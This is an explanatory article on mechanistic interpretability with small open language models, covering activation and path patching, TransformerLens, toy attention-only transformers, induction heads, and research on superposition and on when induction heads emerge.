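# Small open language models in interpretability research

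## What it takes to look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Most of the networks studied are language models, which predict how a text continues. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but researchers outside the big AI laboratories have done much of the work on far smaller ones: toy transformers with one or two layers; OpenAI's GPT-2 small from 2019; the TinyStories models, which were trained on simple children's stories; and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. Nearly all of these are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. Researchers have tested case by case whether the findings also hold in the large models that people use every day.

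Researchers prefer small models mostly for practical reasons. These reasons are easiest to see by following one prediction through a model and then trying to interfere with it.

### From tokens to a prediction

Most readers would complete the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ..." with "John". The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257 entries). Here each word is a single token, and so is the comma, which makes sixteen tokens, or seventeen with the start marker that researchers usually put in front.

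A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each position that every component reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Write $h_{\ell}$ for the residual stream after block $\ell$ and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each block then computes

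$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Since each step only adds, the final value is the starting value plus the output of every component. This makes it much easier to work out how much a particular component contributed.

The attention layer consists of attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position so far, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up "values" from those positions in proportion to the weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that determining which positions a head reads from (query and key) and what it copies from them (value) are separable calculations, so researchers can study each on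 its own. The MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small, processes each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only after attention heads have moved it to the current one.

After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities. For the milk sentence, only two of the 50,257 scores matter much, and the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score for the right next token minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name.

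Neel Nanda works through this very sentence in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to the software library that many researchers use for such work. GPT-2 small's logit difference between "John" and "Mary" is 4.276, which makes John about 72 times as probable. If the second half begins "John gave" instead, the same difference drops to −2.738, and Mary becomes about 15 times as probable as John. (Some of the lopsidedness probably has nothing to do with the sentence. The model's output stage favours John over Mary by about 1.3 whatever the prompt.)

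### Why researchers need more than the text

Someone with only a chat window could have established a fair amount of this. By swapping the names and collecting the answers, they could find that the model tends to pick whichever person is not doing the giving. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this approach behavioural interpretability, in which the researcher studies pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box. The answers alone cannot show which components compare the names, or in what order.

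Seeing a model's internal values (its activations) helps, but it doesn't show which of them affect the answer, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use. To find out whether a value matters, a researcher has to change it in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. An interface that returns only text allows neither, so researchers need to run the model itself on a machine where they control every step. They can do this with a closed model only if they work for the company that owns it or get special access, so everyone else needs models with open weights.

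The standard experiment is activation patching: replacing an internal value with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, boils it down to two prompts and three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to logits. With the milk sentence it goes like this. Run the "clean" prompt, in which Mary gives, and save its activations. Run the "corrupted" prompt, in which John gives, and note the logit difference. Then run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one. The notebook scores the outcome as

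$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a logit difference. A patch that does nothing scores 0 and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. A patched logit difference of 0.77, halfway between −2.738 and 4.276, would score 0.5.

Nanda patches the residual stream at the start of each of the twelve layers and at each of the seventeen positions, for a total of 204 patched runs. In the early layers, patching has an effect only at the giver's name in the second half of the sentence, because that is the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), attention heads move the information to the final position, where the model uses it to choose a name.

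In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about two choices that affect what such an experiment can find. One is which second prompt to use. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation instead locates the parts that track the language, and may not affect factual recall. Patching only traces the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any component that responds identically to both, however important that component is.

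The other choice is which direction to patch. Copying clean values into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which values are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into the clean run ("noising") shows which values are necessary for it. The two can identify different components, even when each component is patched separately in both directions. For example, if a component C works only when both A and B work, noising finds A and B because breaking either one stops C. Denoising misses them because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both, but noising misses them because C still works when one is broken. Real transformers contain both arrangements, so a researcher who patches in only one direction can overlook part of a mechanism.

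### Circuits and connections

Researchers hope to find a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about the milk. To test it, they switched off each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names, then checked how much of the logit difference remained. Averages work better than zeros because later components may depend on an earlier one's typical output.

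A circuit in this sense is specific to a task and a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't support claims about inputs outside that set, and that researchers rarely show that the circuit they found is the smallest one that suffices.

Ordinary patching finds components but is poor at finding the connections between them, because changing a head's output changes everything downstream of it. If the logit difference moves, the head may have acted on the output directly, or it may have fed some later head that did. Path patching separates these possibilities by patching one connection between two components. Wang and colleagues do it in four forward passes:

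1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save those too.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the altered run and every other head frozen at its original output. Save the input that the receiving component would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with that saved value, and let everything after it recompute as normal.

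The change in logit difference on the last pass measures the strength of the connection. Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, but the MLP layers still recompute, so a "direct" connection may still pass through an MLP. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They also introduced a score for hypotheses about which paths matter. A hypothesis scores 100% if its chosen paths alone reproduce the full model's behaviour, 0% if it does no better than assuming that no path matters, and below zero if it does worse than that.

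### What the experiments cost

Studying a language model takes far less computation than training one. Nanda estimates that GPT-2 was trained on about 22 billion tokens, each of which required a forward pass and a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters. The 204 patched runs above process about 3,500 tokens and don't adjust any parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights can study the model without repeating the training.

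Researchers have to fit a model's weights into memory, preferably that of a GPU, which runs these models quickly. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up, which is four at standard precision and two at half precision. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters (tables that list 85 million leave out the embeddings), so at four bytes each it needs about 0.5 GB. Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, needs 24 GB even at two bytes each. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at two bytes each, more than a single 80 GB data-centre card can hold. Storing activations takes additional memory.

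Larger models require more experiments as well as more memory. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing each head once takes 144 patches. Path patching tests pairs of heads, each made up of one head and another in a later layer. Twelve layers form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of layers, each with 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 80 layers of 64 heads. The same calculation gives 3,160 × 4,096, or nearly 13 million pairs.

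| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 0.5 GB | 140 GB |
| Attention heads | 144 | 5,120 |
| Pairs of an earlier-layer and a later-layer head | 9,504 | 12,943,360 |
| Neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt | 38 million | 2.7 billion |

A single prompt pair proves little, so Wang and colleagues averaged each path patch over more than 200 prompt pairs. Even if a researcher saves the first two passes and reuses them for every connection, each pair of heads still needs two new passes per prompt pair. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take about 3.8 million forward passes, or some 65 million tokens if all the prompts were as long as the milk sentence. That is still far less computation than training the model. The same sweep over Chinchilla would take 5.2 billion passes and 88 billion tokens, four times as much text as GPT-2 was trained on,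 through a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. Testing a head's query, key and value inputs separately would triple these figures.

Researchers don't have to test every pair of components. Wang and colleagues started at the logits, found the few heads that affect them directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and kept working backwards. This takes far fewer runs, but after each step someone has to inspect the results and decide what to patch next. The time a sweep takes therefore matters more than the total bill would suggest. Barez and colleagues likewise note that mechanistic work takes researcher time and slows iteration, in addition to requiring computing.

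There is also a mathematical shortcut. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch instead of carrying it out. The estimate for a component is the difference between its two activations multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as that activation changes:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \left(n(x_{\text{altered}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

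Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component, whereas ordinary patching of Chinchilla's neurons on one long prompt would take 2.7 billion runs. However, a gradient describes only small changes. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, its gradient is close to zero, and the estimate can miss the effect of a patch that would completely redirect the head. Estimates also go wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues reduce both errors and recommend using the method as a filter, then checking the top candidates with real patching. The method makes large models much more practical to study, but it doesn't reduce the 140 GB memory requirement, and the backward pass needs additional memory.

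### TransformerLens and the free notebook

Ordinary software for language models is designed to train them or run them fast, so even a model that fits on a laptop is awkward to patch with it. Large laboratories built their own tools for accessing a model's internals, such as Anthropic's Garcon. When Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, he found no comparable public tool and wrote TransformerLens, which was first released in 2022.

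The library can run a prompt and save every activation under a standard name. It also attaches a "hook" to each activation, a point where the researcher's own function can take the current value and return a different one. The patching experiment on the milk sentence needs only a few dozen lines of code. Early versions also rewrote every supported model into one common format, so code written for one model ran on another with only the model name changed. The demo notebook offers more than 40 models this way, including twelve toy models that Nanda trained for the purpose.

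Many people relied on Google Colab, which runs code notebooks in a web browser and provides a free GPU. In 2022 and 2023 that was usually an Nvidia T4 with 16 GB of memory. GPT-2 small takes up about a thirtieth of that, which leaves room for saved activations and for running many prompts at once. Pythia-12B does not fit at two bytes per parameter, and a 70-billion-parameter model is far too large. Nanda promoted the use of small models to newcomers, telling them that many important open problems needed only "a small model in a Colab notebook".

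The software also favored small models. The version of TransformerLens in the demo notebook could not spread a model over several GPUs, which Nanda thought desirable for models above about 7 billion parameters. The common format also meant that somebody had to re-implement each new architecture by hand, and any mistake could make the copy behave differently from the original. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of a redesign released in April 2026, Larson (2026) calls adding models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions and admits that support lagged behind the field. Researchers who wanted to start right away therefore had good reason to pick GPT-2.

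The redesign keeps each model's original code and wraps the standard hooks around it, which brought the total to 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. When it was released, the new loading system could not yet split a model across several GPUs.

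## Attention-only transformers with one or two layers

Patching shows what a model's parts do by running the model repeatedly. If the model is simple enough, researchers can work out much of this from the weights alone by multiplying matrices. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic did this for transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They left out MLP layers partly because they had made far less progress on them than on attention heads, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

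### What removing the MLP layers makes possible

A neuron in an MLP layer adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total, so its output can't be split into a separate contribution from each input. ReLU, the simplest such function, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An input of 2 alone gives 2, and an input of −3 alone gives 0. Together they total −1, which also gives 0, so the effect of the first input depends on the second.

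An attention head has only one step like this, the softmax that converts match scores into attention weights. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs on the same text. The first run records how much each position attends to each earlier one, and the second holds those weights fixed. What remains is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, so a researcher can expand the brackets as in school algebra. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into residual-stream values, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, which turns those values into logits, and $H$ the combined action of the attention heads, then a one-layer model computes

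$$W_U\,(1 + H)\,W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H W_E$$

Each term on the right is a path from the input tokens to the output, and the paths simply add up. (Layer normalisation complicates this a little, because it rescales each position by an amount that depends on the text. The rest of that operation folds into the neighbouring matrices, and the paper leaves the rescaling out.)

Most of the models had twelve heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers, the same as GPT-2 small.

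### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers computes only $W_U W_E$. Since nothing moves information between positions, the model must predict the next token from the current one alone, so at best it learns how often each token follows another. For example, "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. A full table of such pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000 would have 2.5 billion entries. The two matrices have about 77 million entries in total, so they can only approximate it. Deeper transformers keep this direct path, which seems to handle pairs that no broader grammatical rule covers.

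Adding one attention layer gives the following logits at position $i$:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV} W_E\,t_j$$

$$A^{h}_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j}\!\left(t_i^{\top}\, W_E^{\top} W^{h}_{QK} W_E\, t_j\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is at position $i$, and $h$ runs over the heads. The formula omits positional information and a constant scaling factor. The first term is the direct path again. Each head adds a term for every position $j$ it can attend to, weighted by its attention $A^{h}_{ij}$.

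Two matrices describe each head. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights and determines which tokens the head attends to. The expanded matrix $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ has an entry for every pair of tokens, showing how strongly the head attends from one to the other. $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output weights and determines what the head copies. The expanded matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ shows how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token.

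Together, the two matrices connect an earlier token, the current one, and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the earlier token from the other two. In one of their examples, an earlier "Israel" followed by a current "K" makes the model more likely to predict "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity to copy tokens. Attending to a token raises the score of that same token, and the QK matrix limits this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads also handle a quirk of the tokeniser, which keeps " Ralph" as one token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph".

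Each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues also looked for a summary number based on the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own scores, and a negative one means that it lowers them. A random matrix has about as many of each. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they browsed the entries. They don't treat the measure as proof, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it copies.

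### Why "keep in mind" also raises "keep in bay"

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two separate matrices, and this leads to errors that would be hard to explain from the outside. For an earlier token $a$, a current token $b$ and a next token $c$, the head's effect has roughly the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

so no part of it depends on $b$ and $c$ together.

A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Suppose the head puts 0.6 of its attention on "keep" when the current word is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the score of "mind" and 3 to the score of "bay". After "in", the head adds 2.4 to "mind" and 1.8 to "bay". After "at", it adds 2.0 to "mind" and 1.5 to "bay". Other numbers would give the same problem, because the current word changes only how much the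 head attends to "keep", not the ratio between what it adds to "mind" and to "bay".

The direct path can make up for some of this by making "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" has appeared. Two heads could handle the phrases separately, but twelve heads for the whole language are too few to give each idiom its own. Elhage and colleagues think the tradeoff probably helps the model overall. They found many such errors in the weights but didn't measure how much they reduced accuracy.

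A list of skip-trigrams doesn't fully describe the model, either. Attention weights have to sum to one, so the effect of "keep" also depends on the other tokens in the text. A head might attend strongly to "keep" in one paragraph and barely at all in another that contains a better match. Large entries in the two matrices therefore show what a head tends to do, but predicting its behavior exactly still requires the whole text.

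Whether anyone "understands" such a model depends on the standard. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of it to understanding a huge linear regression or knowing how to query a large database. They know what every number means, but there are far too many for a person to keep in mind.

### The induction head in a two-layer model

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output to form its queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change which positions the second-layer head attends to. V-composition moves information in two steps, one per head, so the pair acts like one extra "virtual" head. Two layers with twelve heads each have 144 such pairs.

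The two-layer model that the paper analyzes relies mainly on K-composition, which it uses to form induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, ordinary English gives no reason to expect "fig" after the meaningless sequence "blue fig seven blue", but a model with induction heads should predict it because "fig" followed the first "blue".

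In the first layer, one head attends from each position to the position before it and writes down which token it found there. After that layer, the residual stream at position $j$ contains its own token plus a record of the previous one:

$$x_j \approx W_E\,t_j + W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\,t_{j-1}$$

In the second layer, the induction head at the last position forms a query from "blue" and compares it with the key at every position. Substituting $x_j$ into the attention score produces several terms, and one of them compares the current token with the token before each candidate:

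$$t_i^{\top}\left(W_E^{\top}\, W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV}\, W_E\right) t_{j-1}$$

If the matrix in brackets has large values where a token is paired with itself, this term is large when the token before position $j$ matches the current token. In the example, this happens at "fig", because "blue" comes before it. Suppose a match scores 8 and everything else scores 0, except for the start marker, which scores 4 because induction heads attend to it when there is no match.

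| Position | Token | Previous token, as recorded by the first-layer head | Score against the query "blue" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | 4 | 2% |
| 1 | blue | start marker | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | fig | blue | 8 | 98% |
| 3 | seven | fig | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 4 | blue | seven | 0 | under 0.1% |

The head puts nearly all its attention on "fig". Its OV matrix copies the attended token, so the score for "fig" goes up and the model predicts it. If the last word had been "green", no position would have matched, 93% of the attention would have gone to the start marker, and the head would have done almost nothing.

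A one-layer model can't do this. Each key depends only on its token and position, so the key for "fig" contains no information about the "blue" before it. The "Ralph" trick comes close, but it works only because " Ralph" is a single token that contains both halves of the pattern.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, where the statistics of ordinary text are no help. The induction heads still attended to the right places, so they had not merely memorised common phrases. The weights also fit the explanation. In every induction head, the bracketed matrix and the OV matrix both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the first matches tokens with themselves and the second copies them.

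"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tests whether virtual heads, which are chains of two heads, matter in aggregate even if no single one does. A normal run records the attention weights, which are then held fixed in later runs. The second run saves each head's output but doesn't add it to the residual stream, leaving only the direct path. The third run adds those saved outputs back in, which allows paths through one head but not through two in sequence. Comparing the model's error between runs shows how much paths of each length contribute. Virtual heads contributed little, and most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer.

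One diagram in the original paper, showing how strongly each first-layer head feeds each second-layer head, was wrong because a bug in the authors' own matrix library filtered out nearly everything except induction-style connections. The corrected version keeps the link to the previous-token head but also shows that two of the induction heads draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The real circuit is therefore somewhat more complicated than the minimal two-step account above. Elhage and colleagues also reported that large models contain many induction heads built on the same principle, but this claim needed much more evidence than the paper offered.

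### Twelve toy models for everyone else

Nelson Elhage had trained the paper's models inside Anthropic. The twelve public ones came from Neel Nanda, a co-author. The one-layer GELU version, Nanda's *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code* (2022), went online in October 2022. Nanda joined DeepMind's interpretability team in early 2023, as the podcast AXRP (2023) mentioned.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes twelve models, three at each depth from one to four layers. At each depth, one model has only attention layers. Another adds MLP layers with GELU, the activation function that GPT-2 uses. The third has MLP layers with SoLU, an activation function that Anthropic designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. All the models have a residual stream of 512 numbers and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Models of the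 same depth started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order, so researchers can compare them without chance differences in initialization or data order. Nanda also saved about 200 checkpoints, or copies of the parameters, over the course of each model's training.

Loading one in TransformerLens takes a single line, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("attn-only-2l")`, and the other models have names like `gelu-1l` and `solu-4l`. The extra argument `checkpoint_index` selects a checkpoint. Every prompt has to begin with the start marker, because Nanda trained the models with it and expects them to break without it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* reference page lists the QK and OV matrices among a loaded model's built-in properties, so a newcomer can go straight to the calculations in the 2021 paper.

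These models have few parameters in their attention heads, which are the parts that matter here. The initial weights of the two-layer attention-only model, which Nanda posted as *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code / model_init.pth*, take up 210 MB, or about 50 million parameters at four bytes each. Only about 2 million of those are in the attention heads, and almost all the rest are in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

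Nanda published a long list of research problems to go with them, and volunteers turned the list into a shared table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its first 23 entries concern toy language models and are graded by difficulty from A, the easiest. One problem is to see how far a person can get in reverse engineering a single neuron in a one-layer model. Such a neuron is about as easy to study as any, since its output goes straight to the logits and no other component uses it. Another is to find out whether adding an MLP layer to a one-layer model fixes errors like "keep in bay", and if so how. A third is to find a task that a model can do and a model one layer shallower can't, then look for the circuit responsible.

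A team that Nanda supervised in the winter of 2022–23 took roughly this last approach. They searched for Python code that the four-layer attention-only model predicted much better than the three-layer one, and chose to study function documentation. When a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, its documentation usually describes them in that order, so after the entry for `size` the next name should be `files`. The four-layer model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

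The circuit is an extended form of induction. An induction head locates `size`, the last argument described in the documentation. In the function's definition, the same head passes `size` forward to the comma after it, and a head in the next layer passes it on to `files`. In the last layer, two heads match the two records of `size` and copy `files`. On a harder version of the task, which blocked simpler strategies such as counting lines, the full model scored 56% and eight heads alone scored 42%, while guessing would score 17%. Adding three heads raised the circuit's score to 58%.

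The three-layer model with GELU MLP layers could also do the task, so four layers weren't strictly necessary. Nanda thought the three-layer attention-only model might simply have lacked width or training data. The circuit's induction head, in the second layer, also acted as a previous-token head in the function's definition. A follow-up classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention weights across 5,000 prompts from the training data and found many other behaviours.

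### The case for toy models

The first of Nanda's two reasons for studying models this small is that some of their mechanisms recur in larger models, so researchers who find one in a small model know what to look for elsewhere. His main example is induction heads, which appeared in every model he and his colleagues had examined by then. Knowing about them helped researchers understand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name. The documentation circuit also gives modest support, since it reuses the induction head as part of a larger mechanism. But Nanda thinks a limited family of important circuits probably doesn't account for how language models learn in general.

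His second reason is that practice in taking apart a simple model teaches researchers which concepts and tools are useful. He credits the 2021 work with much of his own understanding of attention. He was less sure of this argument than of the first.

One objection to studying two-layer transformers is that people want to understand models with dozens of layers, so work on a toy model is useful only if something carries over. Nanda called this a pretty valid objection, and admitted that some techniques that work well in toy models seem to generalise less well. One of them is the composition score, the measure behind the faulty diagram, which in its correct form divides the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the sizes of the matrices. Nanda reports that it identifies induction heads well in toy models but does poorly on the name circuit in GPT-2 small. He suspects that it works best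 when two heads do little except feed one another. If so, it should become less useful as heads take on more functions, and a head in the documentation circuit already has several in a model with only four layers.

Toy models trained on a single task carry an additional risk. In his list, Nanda suggested training a tiny attention-only model on an artificial version of the name-choosing task and comparing it with GPT-2 small. Adhikari (2026) did something very close to this in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. A model with one layer and two heads, and no MLP layers or normalisation, solved the task perfectly. One head contributed additively and the other contrastively, and both were needed to pick the right name. A second model, with two layers of one head each, did comparably well through query and key composition.

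GPT-2 small solves the natural-language version of the task with several groups of heads that pass information along in stages. A one-layer model cannot do this, so it must use a different method. The experiment shows that a very simple model can do the task, but anyone who studied this toy model first would have formed the wrong idea about GPT-2. Nanda's own models are less prone to this problem because they learned from ordinary text and code, where a head has to be useful for many kinds of prediction. Overall, he guessed that enough carries over from toy models to justify a good deal of work on them, provided that researchers keep testing whether it does.

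### What happened to the MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought their method could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads depend on the MLP layers' outputs.

Part of the method does survive when the MLP layers return. In a one-layer model, the total that a neuron receives before it applies its curved function is still a sum over paths:

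$$a_{\text{pre}} = W_I W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_I W^h_{OV} W_E\,t_j$$

where $W_I$ holds the MLP layer's input weights. A researcher can read off which tokens excite a neuron, either directly or through a given head, and multiplying the layer's output weights by $W_U$ shows which next tokens the neuron favours. The trouble was with the neurons themselves. Most of them responded to no single thing that the authors could name.

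By February 2023, when Chris Olah added an update to the paper, other researchers had also found that a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is Python code") than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features. If that is right, the neuron is the wrong unit to study, and reading its weights more carefully won't help much.

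Later methods therefore try to find better units. Sparse autoencoders represent a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Anthropic trained one on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer in 2023. Transcoders replace a layer's whole calculation with a simpler function that gives similar results. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, credit such methods with significant advances but object that the substitute has a different mathematical form from the model, so it doesn't show which of the model's weights perform the calculation or how to change them to get a particular effect.

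Their alternative analyzes the weights again, this time including the MLP layers. They split every weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. They also train a second network to predict which of these pieces the model needs for each token of text. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. Checking every combination is impossible, so during training they try random ones and also search for the one that changes the output most. The search matters because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing only one would then break the model, but a test that always removed every unneeded piece at once would miss this, because removing both changes nothing.

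Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. Under standard training objectives, their pieces reproduced the model's output with a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders did, and were about as easy to interpret. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected. The method also works on attention layers, where some of the computations it found span several heads. Reading the QK and OV matrices one head at a time, as researchers had done since 2021, would have split up those computations.

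## Induction heads in small and large models

Much of the evidence that large models also contain induction heads comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Largely the same group at Anthropic had earlier found the heads in two-layer models. The paper is the best-known test of upward transfer, which means whether a finding from a small model holds in a larger one. Induction heads have since become the field's standard example, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

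The paper makes three claims that are easy to confuse: that large models have induction heads, that these heads copy repeated text as they do in toy models, and that they account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text. The third claim attracted the most attention and has held up worst.

### The models and the measurements

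Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, all trained at Anthropic. Six were attention-only models with one to six layers, and six more had the same depths with MLP layers added. The group trained all twelve again on a dataset of books, to check that the results didn't depend on the data. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The group used the last four to test a change to the architecture. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, but the full-scale ones had only 14 or 15.

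Identifying induction heads from the weights gets much harder once a model has MLP layers, so the researchers defined them by their behaviour instead, as heads that do both prefix matching and copying. To score prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured how much of a head's attention went to the token that had followed the current one earlier. The copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to, compared with other tokens.

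To measure in-context learning, they compared the model's loss at two positions in a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so lower is better. With the sign arranged so that a higher score means more learning, the measure is

$$\text{in-context score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

averaged over 10,000 texts. If a model makes good use of the extra 450 tokens, it should predict the 500th token better than the 50th. A score of 0.4 means that it typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

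Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where researchers show a model several worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and check whether it can do the next one. Olsson and colleagues knew their loss measure was different and chose it because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Much of the later dispute stems from this decision.

### The jump early in training

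In every model with more than one layer, the in-context score rose abruptly early in training, from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. In the small models the rise came a little sooner, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed at the same time. The change was large enough to show up as a bump in the overall training loss, which otherwise flattened smoothly. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

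The researchers also compared predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. Afterwards the model was much better at finishing "Dursleys", which recurs in the text. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then. A newly formed copying mechanism would produce both changes.

The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens isn't a constant of nature. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many different batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per update) and context sizes $C$ (the number of tokens per text). They also used the public Pythia checkpoints, for a range of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens at which the heads appear closely follows

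$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values. Doubling the batch size delays the heads by about 55% in tokens, although they arrive after fewer updates. Model size was the only variable they tried that made no significant difference. For upward transfer this is about as good a result as anyone could hope for, since it means that a cheap model can show when the heads will form in an expensive one.

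Whether induction heads form also depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text with controlled amounts of repetition and found that how often a token recurred mattered, but how reliably the same token followed it mattered more. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed.

In natural text, induction heads emerge after fewer updates when contexts are longer, but theoretical work does not fully match this. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal task in a modified transformer and found that the time these heads take to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic task, and suggest that longer natural texts make retrieval harder but also contain more repetition to learn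 from.

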